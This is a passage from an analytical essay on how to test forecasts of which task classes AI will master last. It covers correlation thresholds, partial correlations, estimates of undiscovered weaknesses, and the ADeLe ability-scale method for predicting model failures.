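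For 40 classes, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10,660. A worthless forecast's correlation varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√39, or 0.16. The correlation must therefore be more than about 1.96 × 0.16 = 0.31 from zero to be significant at the 5% level. That is a weak standard, because a forecast with a correlation of 0.31 typically misses a class's rank by about 14 places, compared with about 16 for a random forecast and about 9 for one with a correlation of 0.7.

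Testing five methods makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If all five were worthless and their results independent, the chance that at least one would pass the 0.31 threshold in either direction would be 23%. Raising the threshold to 0.41 would bring that chance back to about 5%. The threshold should also rise if many classes depend on the same skill, such as seeing fine detail in pictures, because one improvement could affect them all at once. If the 40 classes provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the threshold for a single method would be about 0.45.

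### Which results would favour each side

Suppose a ranking of tasks based on current failures has a correlation of 0.6 with how far those tasks lag in later systems, even though developers have changed their training methods. That would be strong evidence against the view that nobody can forecast particular weaknesses. But it wouldn't show that the failures critics cite improve the forecast, because current scores might have predicted the lag just as well.

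To find out, the researchers should check whether a method adds anything to current scores. If a method's ranking has correlation a with the result, current scores have correlation b with the result, and the two rankings have correlation c with each other, the partial correlation is

(a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²)).

The partial correlation measures how well the method predicts the result after allowing for current scores. Suppose b is 0.6 and c is 0.8. If the diagnosed causes also have a correlation of 0.6 with the result, their partial correlation is 0.25, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 40 classes. If that correlation is 0.7 instead, the partial correlation is 0.46, which is statistically significant. In that case, it would be worth paying researchers to diagnose failures.

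If diagnosed causes predicted well and current failures did not, that would support Erdil's advice to estimate how hard a task is instead of listing what AI gets wrong. A clearly negative correlation for human-rated difficulty would support Moravec's paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Narayanan says nobody has used such a sample.

If none of the methods predicted the result, that would support the view that particular weaknesses can't be forecast, but 40 classes are too few to prove it. A method with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass the 0.31 threshold about 90% of the time, but one with a true correlation of 0.3 would fail slightly more often than not. A measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true value of up to about 0.3. The researchers would need about 100 classes to rule out a correlation of 0.2.

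A good ranking might also be of little practical use if AI mastered all 40 classes within a few months, so the researchers should check predictions of long lags separately. Suppose "most tasks" means 36 of the 40 classes, and AI masters each of the last four at least a year after it masters the 36th. A forecaster who picked four classes at random would have only a 4.3% chance of naming two or more of those last four, so naming even two correctly would be good evidence of skill.

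Researchers could run part of this test now, because anyone can still download open models from 2023 and 2024. They could give those models newly written questions and check whether the scores predict which classes the best models of 2026 do worst on. The same test would work for human variation, which doesn't depend on AI. It would be a less fair test of diagnosed causes, because researchers now know which problems reasoning models solved.

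### A deadline and a threshold for unnamed gaps

A forecast that AI will have gaps nobody has named can never be proved false without a deadline, because a gap could always appear later. It also needs a threshold, because AI will probably be bad at something, which makes the forecast almost certain to be true. A testable version would be that one year after AI masters 36 of the 40 classes, it will still be below the adult level on at least 5% of ordinary work tasks outside those classes. Forecasters should also agree on a final date, such as the end of 2040, and treat the question as unresolved if AI has not mastered 36 classes by then.

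To score this forecast, researchers could ask workers who had never seen the list to record their tasks for a week, remove the tasks in the listed classes, and draw 300 of the rest at random. The forecast would be right if AI were below the adult level on 30 of them (10%), and wrong if it were below that level on only three. At a true rate of 5%, the count would usually be between 8 and 22, so a result in that range would be inconclusive. Researchers would also need new questions for these tasks and a comparison with human workers, since AI could fall short on a task that people often get wrong too.

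The threshold should depend on what the forecaster is worried about. A 5% threshold might suit someone who expects AI to help most workers, but someone who expects it to replace them needs to know about much rarer failures, since a job combines many skills. If researchers found no failures among 300 tasks, they could be fairly confident only that the true rate was below 1%.

Researchers can also estimate today how many weaknesses nobody has found. Suppose one team searches for classes of tasks on which models are clearly worse than adults and finds 20. A second team searches separately and finds 15, including 10 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found two thirds of the second team's list. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 of them, so about five remain.

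This method assumes that the teams search independently. If both tend to try puzzles and pictures, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. But even a rough estimate would be better than a count of surprising failures, because it takes into account how often the two searches find the same failures. Repeating the exercise with each new generation of models would show whether the number of hidden weaknesses was falling.

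### What ADeLe can predict

A method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) already predicts which questions a model will get wrong. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) describe questions by the abilities they demand rather than by their benchmark. They rate each question on 18 scales that run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person.

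GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. The researchers gave the questions to 15 models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale.

These profiles explain results that otherwise seem to conflict about whether a model can reason. One small DeepSeek reasoning model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on the three main reasoning scales. It scored 90.5% on school mathematics problems with typical demands of 2 or less on those scales, and 13.3% on olympiad problems with demands of around 4 or 5.

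The researchers trained a separate program for each model to predict which questions it would get right, using the demand ratings and that model's own results. They scored each program by the chance that it gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the program had to predict | Average over 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
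|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. The results for each model come from the 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that predictions got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks partly because the other benchmarks didn't cover the same combinations of demands. They also had too few very hard questions to find the limits of models such as o1.

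Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The figure appears to be GPT-4o's 0.88 from the table, which is for familiar tasks and isn't the share of correct predictions. For example, a program that always predicted success for o1 would be correct 84.3% of the time, because o1 got that share of the questions right, but it would score only 0.5 on the researchers' measure.

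Predicting how a model will do on a new task is also much easier if the model already exists. ADeLe can measure an existing model's abilities by giving it thousands of questions. Forecasters can't test a future model, so they have to predict how fast each ability will improve.

Suppose one class of tasks requires a logic ability of 6 and another requires a spatial ability of 4, while today's best model has a logic ability of 5 and a spatial ability of 3.5. The model is closer to mastering the spatial tasks. But if the best model's logic ability rises by 1 a year and its spatial ability by 0.1, it will reach the level required for the logic tasks in one year and for the spatial tasks in five. A forecast based only on today's gaps would wrongly predict that the spatial tasks will be mastered first.

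Abilities improve unevenly when training methods change. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models were especially strong at logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information and understanding other people's minds, while knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. A forecaster who assumed in early 2024 that all 18 abilities would improve together would have missed this difference.

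ADeLe has other limits as a guide to which tasks will lag. It covers only text, so it leaves out reading pictures, one of the most persistent weaknesses so far. Few of its questions demand much spatial reasoning or understanding of other people. Its ratings also often don't explain the easy-task failures that puzzle forecasters. A question like the car wash one would probably get low ratings on most scales, so the program would predict that a strong model would answer it correctly.

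ADeLe would still be useful in the 40-class test. Researchers could use its scales to check that their sample covered a wide range of demands. They could also measure each new model's abilities, extrapolate the 18 trends, and test the resulting ranking as a sixth method. If that ranking predicted the order better than current scores did, forecasters could identify lagging tasks before any model had tried them.
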